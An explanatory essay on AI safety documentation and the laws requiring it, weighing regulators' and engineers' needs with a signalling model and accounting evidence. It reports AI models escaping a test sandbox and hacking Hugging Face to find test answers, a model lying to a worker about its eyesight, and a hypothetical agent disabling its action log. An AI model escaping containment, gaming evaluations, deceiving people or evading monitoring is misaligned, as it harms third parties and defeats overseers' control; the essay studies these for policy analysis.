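# Can one document serve both regulators and safety engineers?

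## The documents, their two readers and the laws that require them

Companies that build large AI models publish documents on what the models can do, what harm they might cause and what the company has done to prevent it. Companies began doing this voluntarily, but since August 2025 laws in the European Union and then California have made parts of it compulsory, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. So one document now often has two kinds of reader. Regulators read it to check whether the company has obeyed the law, and safety engineers read it to learn what could go wrong. "Safety engineer" here means anyone whose job is to find and reduce hazards in a system, including AI safety researchers.

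A company may not be able to satisfy both regulators and safety engineers with one document. A legal duty to document may push developers to write down reasoning that would otherwise go unrecorded, but it may also lead them to write defensively. Every written statement carries some legal exposure, the chance that someone will use it against its author in enforcement or a lawsuit. The safest sentence is therefore often boilerplate, text so general that it would fit another product or company unchanged. Boilerplate is of little use to engineers and only slightly more useful to regulators.

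### Six kinds of document

A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a new AI model's abilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model. Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a page or two to accompany any trained model, but a card for a leading model can now run past two hundred pages. In its card for GPT-4 (March 2023), OpenAI described a test in which the model got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. Outsiders would probably never have heard of this without the card.

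A risk report is a periodic assessment, with reasons, of how much risk a developer's models pose after safeguards. It consists mostly of argument, while a system card consists mostly of results. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a pilot risk report on the danger of its models sabotaging the people and organizations that rely on them. Anthropic judged that risk to be very low, but not zero.

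Both rest on the safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and managing severe risks, which some laws now require the developer to follow. The framework relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

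The other three documents come from older industries. A technical file is the documentation a manufacturer or developer must keep so that an authority can check compliance. Makers of pacemakers and elevators have kept such files in Europe for decades, but the public almost never sees them. The closest thing to an example for AI models is the Model Documentation Form that came with the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. This blank form covers architecture, training, energy use and other topics, with boxes beside each entry to show which readers should receive it.

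A risk register lists risks with their ratings, owners and planned measures. The British government keeps one for the whole country and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The 2023 edition rated 89 risks, from pandemics to attacks on undersea cables, by likelihood and impact.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The energy company EDF must hold one for its Sizewell B nuclear power station in England as a condition of its site license. The author starts with a top claim (the reactor is safe to operate within these limits), breaks it into smaller claims, and ties each of those to evidence such as inspections or calculations. Unlike a collection of test results, a safety case explains how the evidence supports the conclusions, so a reader can challenge the reasoning.

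In practice these documents overlap, and they go by different names in the laws. California's "frontier AI framework" is a safety framework, and the EU's "technical documentation" is a technical file. The EU Code's "Model Report" combines elements of a system card and a risk report, with a small part of a safety case.

### What each reader needs

A regulator reads a document to check its statements against a rule. Someone has to be responsible for each statement, so that the authority knows whom to pursue if it is false. The EU's list of contents for the technical file includes test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", according to the copy of the law kept by the firm Mishcon de Reya. It also helps if companies report in the same way. In Senate Bill 53, the state's AI law, California's legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. It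 gave this as a reason for acting and wanted reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public collection of AI laws, reproduces the text.

An engineer's needs are messier. She wants to know the hazards, including those nobody has fixed yet, and the argument that leads from the tests to the conclusion, because a sound test can support a bad inference. Failed tests matter to her at least as much as passed ones because they show where work is needed next. She also wants to know what the document's writers are unsure about, and how unsure they are. Finally, she needs to know the system's current state, which is difficult to document for AI because developers keep changing models and the software around them after release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warned that an accurate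 conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They proposed that auditors attach explicit assumptions and validity conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when these no longer hold.

Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The regulator can work with a statement that on 3 March, version 2.1 scored 31% on the test named in section 4 of the framework, where the threshold is 50%. The engineer would ask what happened to the runs that crashed, whether better prompting would raise the score, who picked 50% and why, and whether the version now on sale is still 2.1. True and relevant answers to these questions could be awkward for the company.

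Regulators and engineers can each read a document the way the other does. The European Commission's AI Office employs technical staff who presumably read like engineers, and an engineer checking whether a colleague followed the framework reads like a regulator. Engineers inside a company can open the test logs, so the document matters to them mainly because somebody had to write the argument down, while engineers outside have only the document. Brundage and colleagues, writing about outside readers in general, observed that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether its results generalize. It also rarely reveals whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

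A document has degraded when it no longer gives a reader the information needed to make a decision. The regulator needs statements it can check, and the engineer needs the hazards, reasoning and uncertainty. A document can degrade for one reader and still serve the other. For example, a page of signed, accurate and comparable scores with no reasoning still serves the regulator but not the engineer.

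### Three tests of usefulness

A document improves safety only if it changes decisions. If the company would have released the same model on the same day with the same safeguards without it, the document may still be a good record, but it didn't make the model safer. Outsiders can seldom observe this directly, so they have to look for traces, such as a delayed launch, an added safeguard or a new experiment ordered because of a finding. Timing also helps, since a report finished on the eve of a launch is unlikely to have shaped it, although the tests behind the report may have.

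One of the three tests is whether the document shows the weakest step in its safety argument, the one that carries most of the doubt. When a developer argues that a model is safe because it did badly on a dangerous task, that step is often the assumption that the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. A document with forty pages on scores and one sentence on the testers' effort may contain nothing false and still mislead the reader about where the doubt lies. This test is the hardest of the three for a company, because a hostile lawyer could use a frank answer to find the weak point in its argument.

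Regulators and engineers both want statements that a reader could prove wrong, and this is where their interests coincide most. No evidence could count against "we take a comprehensive approach to cyber risk". But someone with access to the model and the tasks could test the statement "The model solved 3 of 40 tasks with ten attempts at each" by running the tasks again. If only the company holds the tasks, outsiders could refute the claim only in theory. This is a large part of the case Brundage and colleagues make for independent auditors with access to non-public information.

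A document can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, the laws require documents to state a model's release date and supported languages, which are easy to check but play no part in safety decisions.

### What the laws now require

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities handle most high-risk systems, together with notified bodies, which member states appoint to assess products before sale. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the general-purpose rules.

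In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover frontier models, which the three states define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Law and start date | Document | Reader | Public or confidential | Required content | Update rule | Maximum penalty |
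|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Technical file for a high-risk system | National authorities, notified bodies | Confidential | Design, test reports, performance limits, sources of risk, human oversight | Continuous | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI: 2 August 2025 | Technical file for a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Confidential | Tasks, architecture, training, testing, evaluation results | Continuous | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
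| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, 2025 | Model Report | AI Office | Confidential; public summary in some cases | Reasons for release, risk analysis, evaluations, safeguards | When the reasoning weakens; about every six months for the most capable models | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 53: 1 January 2026 | Safety framework | Public | Public, with redactions | Ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
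| California SB 53 | Transparency report (a system card can count) | Public | Public, with redactions | Basic facts; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments and results | With each new or substantially modified model | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
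| California SB 53 | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Within 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | The four California documents, plus a disclosure statement | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
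| Illinois SB 315: 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | The four California documents, a disclosure statement and an audit report | Public; emergency management agency; Attorney General | As in California; audit report public with redactions | As in California; audit covers compliance and internal controls | Incidents within 72 hours; statement and audit yearly | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

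The date in the table's first row is new. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and some compliance guides still give that date. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The omnibus did not change the general-purpose duties. They have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers with models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

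The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the technical file to demonstrate that the system complies and to give authorities and notified bodies what they need to assess that. It does not name engineers as readers, though the required contents would interest them too. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the system's purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier versions, and its connections to other software. The file must also cover limits in performance and, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, "foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risks". A developer could describe these as candidly as an engineer would, but might not, because the file is written for authorities that can fine it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 11 Technical Documentation*, a compliance checklist.

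Article 11 also requires the manufacturer to draw up a single set of documentation when a high-risk system is part of a product, such as a medical device, that other EU safety law covers. This gives only limited support to the idea of a single document, because combining two regulators' needs is much easier than combining a regulator's with an engineer's.

The core duty for developers of general-purpose models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, is to keep an up-to-date file on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over "upon request". Developers must prepare separate documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own products, so the Act already requires different documents for different readers. The file's contents depend on the model's size and risk profile, according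 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The first items in DATUREX's *Annex XI* are factual: intended tasks, use policies, release date, architecture and number of parameters, input and output formats, and license. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must provide more, including a detailed account of evaluation methods and adversarial testing.

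The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise describes this file as one that developers provide on request. This matters for the decision test because, until the AI Office asks for the file, it may have no reader outside the company and affects safety only if people inside use it.

The Model Report in the Code of Practice comes closest to what an engineer would want. A signatory sends the report to the AI Office by the time it puts a systemic-risk model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report has to justify the decision to release the model, state the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is close to asking the developer for the weakest step in its argument. The developer also has to supply evaluation results with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so the AI Office can judge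 the scores for itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the Model Report. Outside researchers get much less from the report, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53 has developers disclose to the public, whereas the EU's AI Act has them disclose to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025). The EU regulator therefore gets its own document, while in California the regulator, the engineer, the journalist and the plaintiff's lawyer mostly read the same one.

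SB 53 replaced a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the way to ensure safety. The requirements for the transparency report reflect that approach. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took under its framework. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law sets no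 minimum length or level of detail for the summaries.

A developer may put all of this in a larger document, and the law lists system cards and model cards as examples. A developer that already publishes a full card has little extra to write, but the card then becomes a legal filing as well as a technical report. The developer can publish it "before, or concurrently with" release, so it can comply by writing up decisions it has already made.

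The text in AGORA also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. On its face, the ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, a standard that leaves much room for dispute. Only large developers can be fined, and only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which makes promises that were once voluntary enforceable.

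Large developers report confidentially on the risk from internal use, which means the company's own staff and AI agents working with a model, often before the public has it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself, a developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Outside researchers therefore cannot read them, although they cover some of the questions that safety researchers care about most, such as whether a model evades oversight inside the company that built it. The developer must also describe publicly, in its safety framework, how it handles such risks in general.

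Developers may also redact a document, which means removing passages from the version that goes to a given reader. They may do so only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, including its definitions, the system card rule and the ban on false statements. It differs in a few places that favor the regulator. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and a developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the state office's agreement. The Act also bars private lawsuits over violations.

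The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement that each large developer hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first such mandate in the country. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of what the company published and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, any material deviations and its internal controls. The audit checks compliance rather than safety, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a poor framework. But it lets one outsider compare the public document with the unredacted version. The version that the company must send to the state is redacted, so the private auditor may see more than the regulator does. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form, to help readers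 verify what developers claim about their models.

An American fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it, though a prosecutor could allege several violations. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If fear of fines affects what companies write, it should affect the documents they prepare for the EU more, although American developers could also face private lawsuits under other laws.

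### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools, disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. Days later OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts the events as OpenAI described them.

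OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing it. It ran them in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, among other means. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

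An engineer at another AI company would want nearly all of this. The models got out through a package service, which is an ordinary convenience. They attacked a third party to score better on a test, and the same incentive could arise in many evaluations. The victim noticed before OpenAI did, which suggests a gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

SB 53 did not require a report of the event, according to KQED. The statute has four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the event comes close to several of them. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the listed risks include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the risk must be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Loss of control of a model describes the event rather well, but it too counts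 only if someone is killed or injured.

The fourth kind is less clear-cut, and both KQED's article and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary leave it out. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and nobody there meant the models to escape, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception of the developer, and the prosecutor would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable basis for concluding that it did not have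 to report the incident to the state.

New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so their 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. The EU Code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was hurt. It is uncertain whether that requirement applies here, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and at least one of these models was still unreleased.

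A narrow definition has some advantages. A state emergency office with few AI specialists could get more reports of minor sandbox failures than it can handle, and a company that had to report every mishap might run fewer risky tests, which are the ones that find problems. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong, though not finished. But the definition is based on harm done, and an engineer learns most from near misses, where the safeguards failed and luck or somebody else's security team prevented the worst. OpenAI may still have had to tell the state something about the episode. If it assessed what the episode meant for catastrophic risk from internal use, a summary of that assessment would belong in its next confidential filing, which engineers at other companies could not read.

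Everything the public knows about the break-in comes from what Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. KQED noted at the time that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that the other companies' silence did not mean they had had none. Then in August 2026 CNN reported, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had had a similar case, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

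## When one statement must satisfy two readers: a model and a test from accounting

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in reached everybody at once, including engineers who wanted to avoid the same failure and officials and lawyers who might hold it against the company. Such a company has to weigh what it gains from one reader's response against what it loses from another's. The economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when readers can still believe what it says. Their model is small enough to solve by hand, and a real case from accounting comes fairly close to it.

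### The model

Farrell and Gibbons model one sender and two receivers in the abstract, but the sender can stand for an AI company and the receivers for a safety engineer and a regulator. The company knows whether its system has a serious hazard, while the engineer and the regulator know only how likely that is. The engineer can then work on a fix or leave the system alone, and the regulator can restrict the system or allow it. Each wants to choose the action that fits the system's actual state, so both want the truth.

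The company's total payoff is the sum of what it gets from each reader's choice. Let v1 be its gain when there is a hazard and the engineer works on a fix rather than leaving the system alone. Let v2 be its gain when there is no hazard and she leaves the system alone rather than working on a needless fix. Let w1 and w2 be the company's corresponding gains from the regulator's right choices with and without a hazard. Any of the four can be negative. The company's report is "cheap talk", the economists' term for claims that are free to make, bind nobody and can't be checked.

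Suppose only the engineer will read the report, and she believes it. If there is a hazard, an honest report gets the company v1, because she works on a fix, and a false one gets it 0. So the company will admit to a hazard only if v1 is at least 0. By the same reasoning, it will truthfully report that there is no hazard only if v2 is at least 0. Both conditions have to hold, because a company that would hide a hazard reports "no serious hazard" in both states, and the engineer learns nothing from that. If only the regulator reads the report, w1 and w2 must both be at least 0.

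When both readers see the same report, it determines both responses. The company then gets v1 + w1 if it is honest about a hazard and still gets 0 if it lies. So a public report can be honest if v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0. When the report reveals the state, Farrell and Gibbons call the outcome a separating equilibrium.

Whatever the payoffs, there is also a pooling equilibrium, in which the report carries no information. The readers know the company's incentives, so they ignore the report and act on the odds they started with. If one system in ten has a serious hazard, the engineer works on a fix only if catching a real hazard is worth more than nine times as much to her as avoiding wasted work. Boilerplate is a common example, which doesn't deceive an alert reader but leaves her no better off than if she hadn't read it.

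Putting the private and public conditions together gives five cases.

| Case | Private reports | One public report |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Honest with both readers | Honest |
| One-sided discipline | Honest with one reader only | Honest |
| Mutual discipline | Honest with neither reader | Honest |
| Subversion | Honest with one reader only | Not honest |
| No communication | Honest with neither reader | Not honest |

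The table has no case in which a company is honest with each reader in private but not with both in public, because two numbers that are at least 0 cannot add up to less than 0. This result depends on having only two states. McLean (2008) gave the sender three possible types in a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, and found cases where the sender can convey information in private but no public statement is credible. Hazards come in degrees, so the two-state result probably makes public reports look slightly better than they are.

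A second reader can discipline or subvert the report, depending on which relationship matters more to the sender. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that could be honest with investors but would always like to discourage a rival from entering its market. If raising money matters most, the rival can learn something from the firm's public statements. If keeping the rival out matters most, neither the rival nor investors can trust those statements. Subversion may also occur in treaty talks, where negotiators who speak in public may only posture.

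Mutual discipline requires that the speaker be tempted to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions. A firm wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe the firm if it spoke to them alone, but both may believe a statement they hear together. An AI company could be in this position if outside researchers repaired its systems for free, because it would then want to exaggerate hazards to them and play hazards down to the regulator. Suppose v1 is 4 and v2 is −1 for the researchers, and w1 is −2 and w2 is 5 for the regulator. The company would lie to either audience alone, but v1 + w1 is 2 and v2 + w2 is 4, both positive, so a joint report would be honest.

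People behave at least roughly as the theory predicts. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested the game in a laboratory with one sender and several receivers. Senders shared more information in games that had a separating equilibrium, and adding another audience changed the communication between the sender and the first receiver.

### A hazard report in numbers

Suppose a company finds a serious hazard. If it reports the hazard honestly, it gains 3 from the engineer's fix and loses 5 from the regulator's restriction. If there is no hazard, it gains 1 from the engineer leaving the system alone and 5 from the regulator's permission.

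| True state | From the engineer | From the regulator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hazard | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| No serious hazard | 1 | 5 | 6 |

When only the engineer reads the report, in both states the company does better by being honest. When the regulator reads it too, disclosing the hazard yields −2 and hiding it yields 0, so the company hides it. In this outcome, called subversion, the engineer loses information that the company would have given her in private, even though her own dealings with the company haven't changed.

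A penalty for false reports can change this. Cheap talk has no penalties, so adding one extends the model, but the American state laws do fine large developers for materially false statements. Suppose the expected penalty is 3, for instance a fine of 30 with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. Lying about the hazard now yields −3, while honesty still yields −2. The net gain from honesty rises from −2 to 1, so the company tells the truth.

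If only the regulator read the report, a penalty of 3 would not be enough to keep the company honest, because the company would lose 5 by telling the truth. When the engineer reads it too, the value of the engineer's fix makes up the difference. With these payoffs, the better format depends on the size of the penalty. Below 2, the company is honest only in a private report to the engineer. Between 2 and 5, one shared report gives both readers the truth, while separate reports would give it only to the engineer. Above 5, the format makes no difference. The thresholds come from made-up numbers, but the middle range exists whenever the company gains from the engineer's fix and loses more from the regulator's restriction.

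However, the penalty applies only to false statements, so a company can avoid it by being vague. If readers take vagueness to mean that nothing is wrong, the company gets 0 from a vague report and −2 from an honest one, so it chooses to be vague. It will report honestly only if readers treat a vague report as an admission, or if the law demands a more definite answer than SB 53 does.

A sender may prefer to say nothing even when readers would believe the truth. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If the employees think the odds are about even and would stay for that chance, he keeps both by not telling them. An AI company whose system has a hazard is in much the same position if its engineers take precautions without being told about it and its regulator allows systems by default.

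### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is evidence. A company that publishes its test tasks along with its scores is not engaging in cheap talk. The model fits statements that outsiders can't check, such as how hard the testers tried or what the company's staff privately worry about.

Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation. A company that publishes a card every few months and gets caught hiding something in one will find it harder to persuade anyone with the next, which gives it a reason to be honest. Their two-state model also leaves out partial disclosure, because a report reveals either everything or nothing. They briefly consider three states and note that a public report might reveal one of them without distinguishing between the other two. Similarly, a company might disclose that a hazard exists but not how bad it is.

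The payoffs from the two readers are also independent in the model. In practice, if the engineer fixes the hazard before the regulator acts, the regulator may have less reason to restrict anything. The 5 in the example would then shrink, and a company that expects a quick fix could be more open.

### Making firms use one set of figures

Farrell and Gibbons themselves discuss an example from accounting. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms could have cut their taxes by changing how they valued inventory, but the change would also have lowered the profits they reported to the stock market. Economists were puzzled that so many firms did not switch, which the presence of the stock market as a second audience would explain. Farrell and Gibbons add that this is not cheap talk, because the tax bill depends directly on the reported number and not only on what the tax authority believes.

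Large firms mostly avoid the dilemma by calculating profit twice. They report book profits to investors, to whom a high figure looks healthy, and taxable income to tax authorities under separate rules (*Measurement Matters*, EU Tax Observatory, 2025). *Book-tax Conformity and Capital Structure* (Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin, 2016) shows that in the United States the ratio of book profit to taxable income rose from about 1.25 in the early 1990s to over 1.8 late in the decade.

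Some academics and officials responded by proposing a single figure for both purposes, or at least a smaller gap between the two figures. Accountants call this higher book-tax conformity. A firm that inflated its profits would then pay more tax, and one that understated them to save tax would disappoint its shareholders. This is the argument for mutual discipline, though its supporters did not use the term. They also expected less paperwork.

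Researchers could test the model using a change in US tax law. Before 1986, some public companies used the accrual method for their investors and the cash method for their taxes. Under the cash method, a firm counts income when the money arrives, while under the accrual method it counts income when it is earned. The accrual method takes more judgment, which managers can use to convey what they know about the business. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 required firms with more than $5 million in sales to use the accrual method for taxes too. The rules for reporting to investors stayed the same, but the choices managers made under them now affected the firm's tax bill.

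Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, asked whether these firms' earnings became more or less informative to investors. They started with 94 firms that earlier researchers had identified and kept 56 after removing those that were too small or lacked data. They compared these with firms whose tax method had not changed, using a total of 3,576 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They measured how strongly a firm's share returns moved with changes in its earnings, because share prices should respond more strongly to earnings figures from which investors learn more.

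Before the reform, the coefficient for the converting firms was 1.712 higher than for the comparison firms. Afterward it fell by 1.740 relative to them, so the difference disappeared. Blaylock and colleagues, who report these figures, repeated the analysis with 4,626 observations and got a fall of 1.748.

The earlier researchers, Guenther, Maydew and Nutter, found that the converting firms began deferring income after the reform, which saved them tax. Investors then learned less from the firms' figures. They should have learned more if, as a supporter of conformity could argue, the firms had merely stopped exaggerating their profits. Hanlon and colleagues conclude that the firms had stopped passing on some of what their managers knew. In the model's terms this is subversion, since the figures had been useful to investors until the tax authority began to rely on them too.

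The result comes from only 56 firms that converted. Their earnings went from unusually informative to about as informative as other firms', so a return toward the average could explain part of the fall. The replication used 53 of the same firms, so it is more a check on the calculation than new evidence.

Another part of the 1986 reform provides similar evidence. From 1987 to 1989, when a company subject to an alternative minimum tax had book profit above its minimum-tax base, it had to add half the difference to that base. Hanlon (2021), in *The Possible Weakening of Financial Accounting from Tax Reforms*, reviews five studies of this rule, all of which found that affected firms reported lower profits to investors. One later estimate put the drop at 17% in response to an effective tax of roughly 10% on book profit. Critics have argued that the five studies' methods exaggerate the effect.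 Hanlon agrees that the results may be more sensitive than the original papers suggested, but she thinks the main finding still holds.

Blaylock and colleagues found that the return demanded by the 1986 firms' shareholders rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to other firms, while the cost of borrowing showed no significant change. Lenders mainly need to know whether a firm can repay them, while shareholders need to know how well it is doing. A regulator checking whether a score is below a threshold is somewhat like the lender, and the engineer is more like the shareholder. If the comparison holds, a shared document could remain useful to the regulator long after the engineer had stopped learning much from it. However, the test on borrowing costs was weak because it used interest on all of a firm's debt, not only on new loans.

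Comparisons between countries give broader but less certain evidence. Atwood, Drake and Myers (2010), in *Book-tax conformity, earnings persistence and the association between earnings and future cash*, measured conformity, or how closely a country ties tax to reported profit, by how much of the variation in firms' tax expense remained unexplained after accounting for pre-tax earnings, foreign income and dividends. Less unexplained variation meant higher conformity. In countries with higher conformity, this year's earnings were a poorer guide to later earnings and cash flows. But countries also differ in their courts, banks and stock markets, and Hanlon notes that the international studies disagree about whether conformity makes firms manipulate their earnings more.

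### Desai's case against two sets of books

Desai (2005) took the opposite view in *The Degradation of Reported Corporate Profits*, arguing that keeping two sets of books had degraded both. Because the two reports followed different rules, managers could mislead investors about their tax savings and the tax authority about their profits. Desai traced this through the scandals at Enron, Tyco and Xerox, where efforts to raise book profits encouraged tax avoidance and efforts to cut taxes led to manipulated accounts. A later paper, *Earnings Management, Corporate Tax Shelters, and Book-Tax Alignment* (2009), analysed a real tax shelter to show how such products let managers manipulate earnings. It suggested that aligning the two sets of books more closely could benefit both investors and tax authorities.

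Three scandals can show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. There is also evidence that a tax cost does not stop companies determined to lie. Hanlon recalls a study which found that companies that had committed accounting fraud paid an average of 11 cents of tax on each dollar of invented profit. They were willing to pay this to keep the fraud hidden.

The best support for Desai comes from China, where regulators instead loosened the link between the two kinds of profit. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the country's switch from accounting standards based on tax rules to international standards that rely more on judgment. The affected firms' earnings became less informative, while those of a comparison group did not. The Chinese reform also gave managers more discretion over what they told investors, whereas the American rules for reporting to investors stayed fixed,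 so the two results do not directly contradict each other. The Chinese result does suggest that when a company prepares a separate document for one reader, someone still has to control what goes into it.

Firms also differ in which reader they put first, much as Farrell and Gibbons would expect. Badertscher, in *Conforming Tax Avoidance and Capital Market Pressure*, found that public firms under more pressure from the stock market, such as those that had recently issued shares, were less willing to save tax by reporting lower profits. The American evidence is somewhat stronger than Desai's on the narrow point that a reader who can impose costs may spoil a document for another reader, but it doesn't show that using separate documents is safe.

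### Profit figures and prose about hazards

The accounting evidence applies best to the parts of an AI document that work like taxable income. A company that concludes its system has reached a capability threshold has to pay for stronger safeguards, much as a company that reports a higher taxable profit has to pay more tax, and the two conclusions leave similar room for judgment. A description of how a system misbehaved in a test has no fixed cost, because a regulator has to interpret it and decide whether to act. The pressure on the writer is therefore probably weaker and certainly harder to predict.

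A system card can also give a score and then explain the reasons to doubt it, whereas a single profit figure can't be high for shareholders and low for the tax authority. This makes it easier to meet both readers' needs in prose, although the regulator can read the doubts too. But a company writing about hazards can leave one out or hide it in boilerplate, while a firm has to report some profit figure every year. The worst outcome in the model, a report with no information, is therefore easier to reach in prose than in accounts.

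Mistakes in accounts also tend to come to light. Income that a firm defers this year will usually appear in a later one, but a hazard that a company leaves out may stay unknown until it hurts somebody. Researchers could detect the loss of information after 1986 because share prices reflected how investors reacted to each year's earnings, but there is no comparable record of what engineers learn from a system card.

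## How legal exposure changes what gets written

A company can, without anybody lying, reword its description of a hazard until the text commits the company to very little. Lawyers who review a draft ask how each sentence would sound in court, and the writers soften the ones that would sound bad.

In an invented example, an engineer tests a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, and finds that the agent sometimes switches off the log of its actions. The table shows what happens to three of her notes during legal review.

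| Engineer's note | Lawyer's worry | Published sentence | What the reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 4 of 50 runs the agent switched off its log. | The company knew, and knew how often. | Agents may in some circumstances interfere with monitoring. | Whether it has ever happened |
| We don't know why. | The company sold something it didn't understand. | Model behavior can be hard to predict. | Whether anyone has found the cause |
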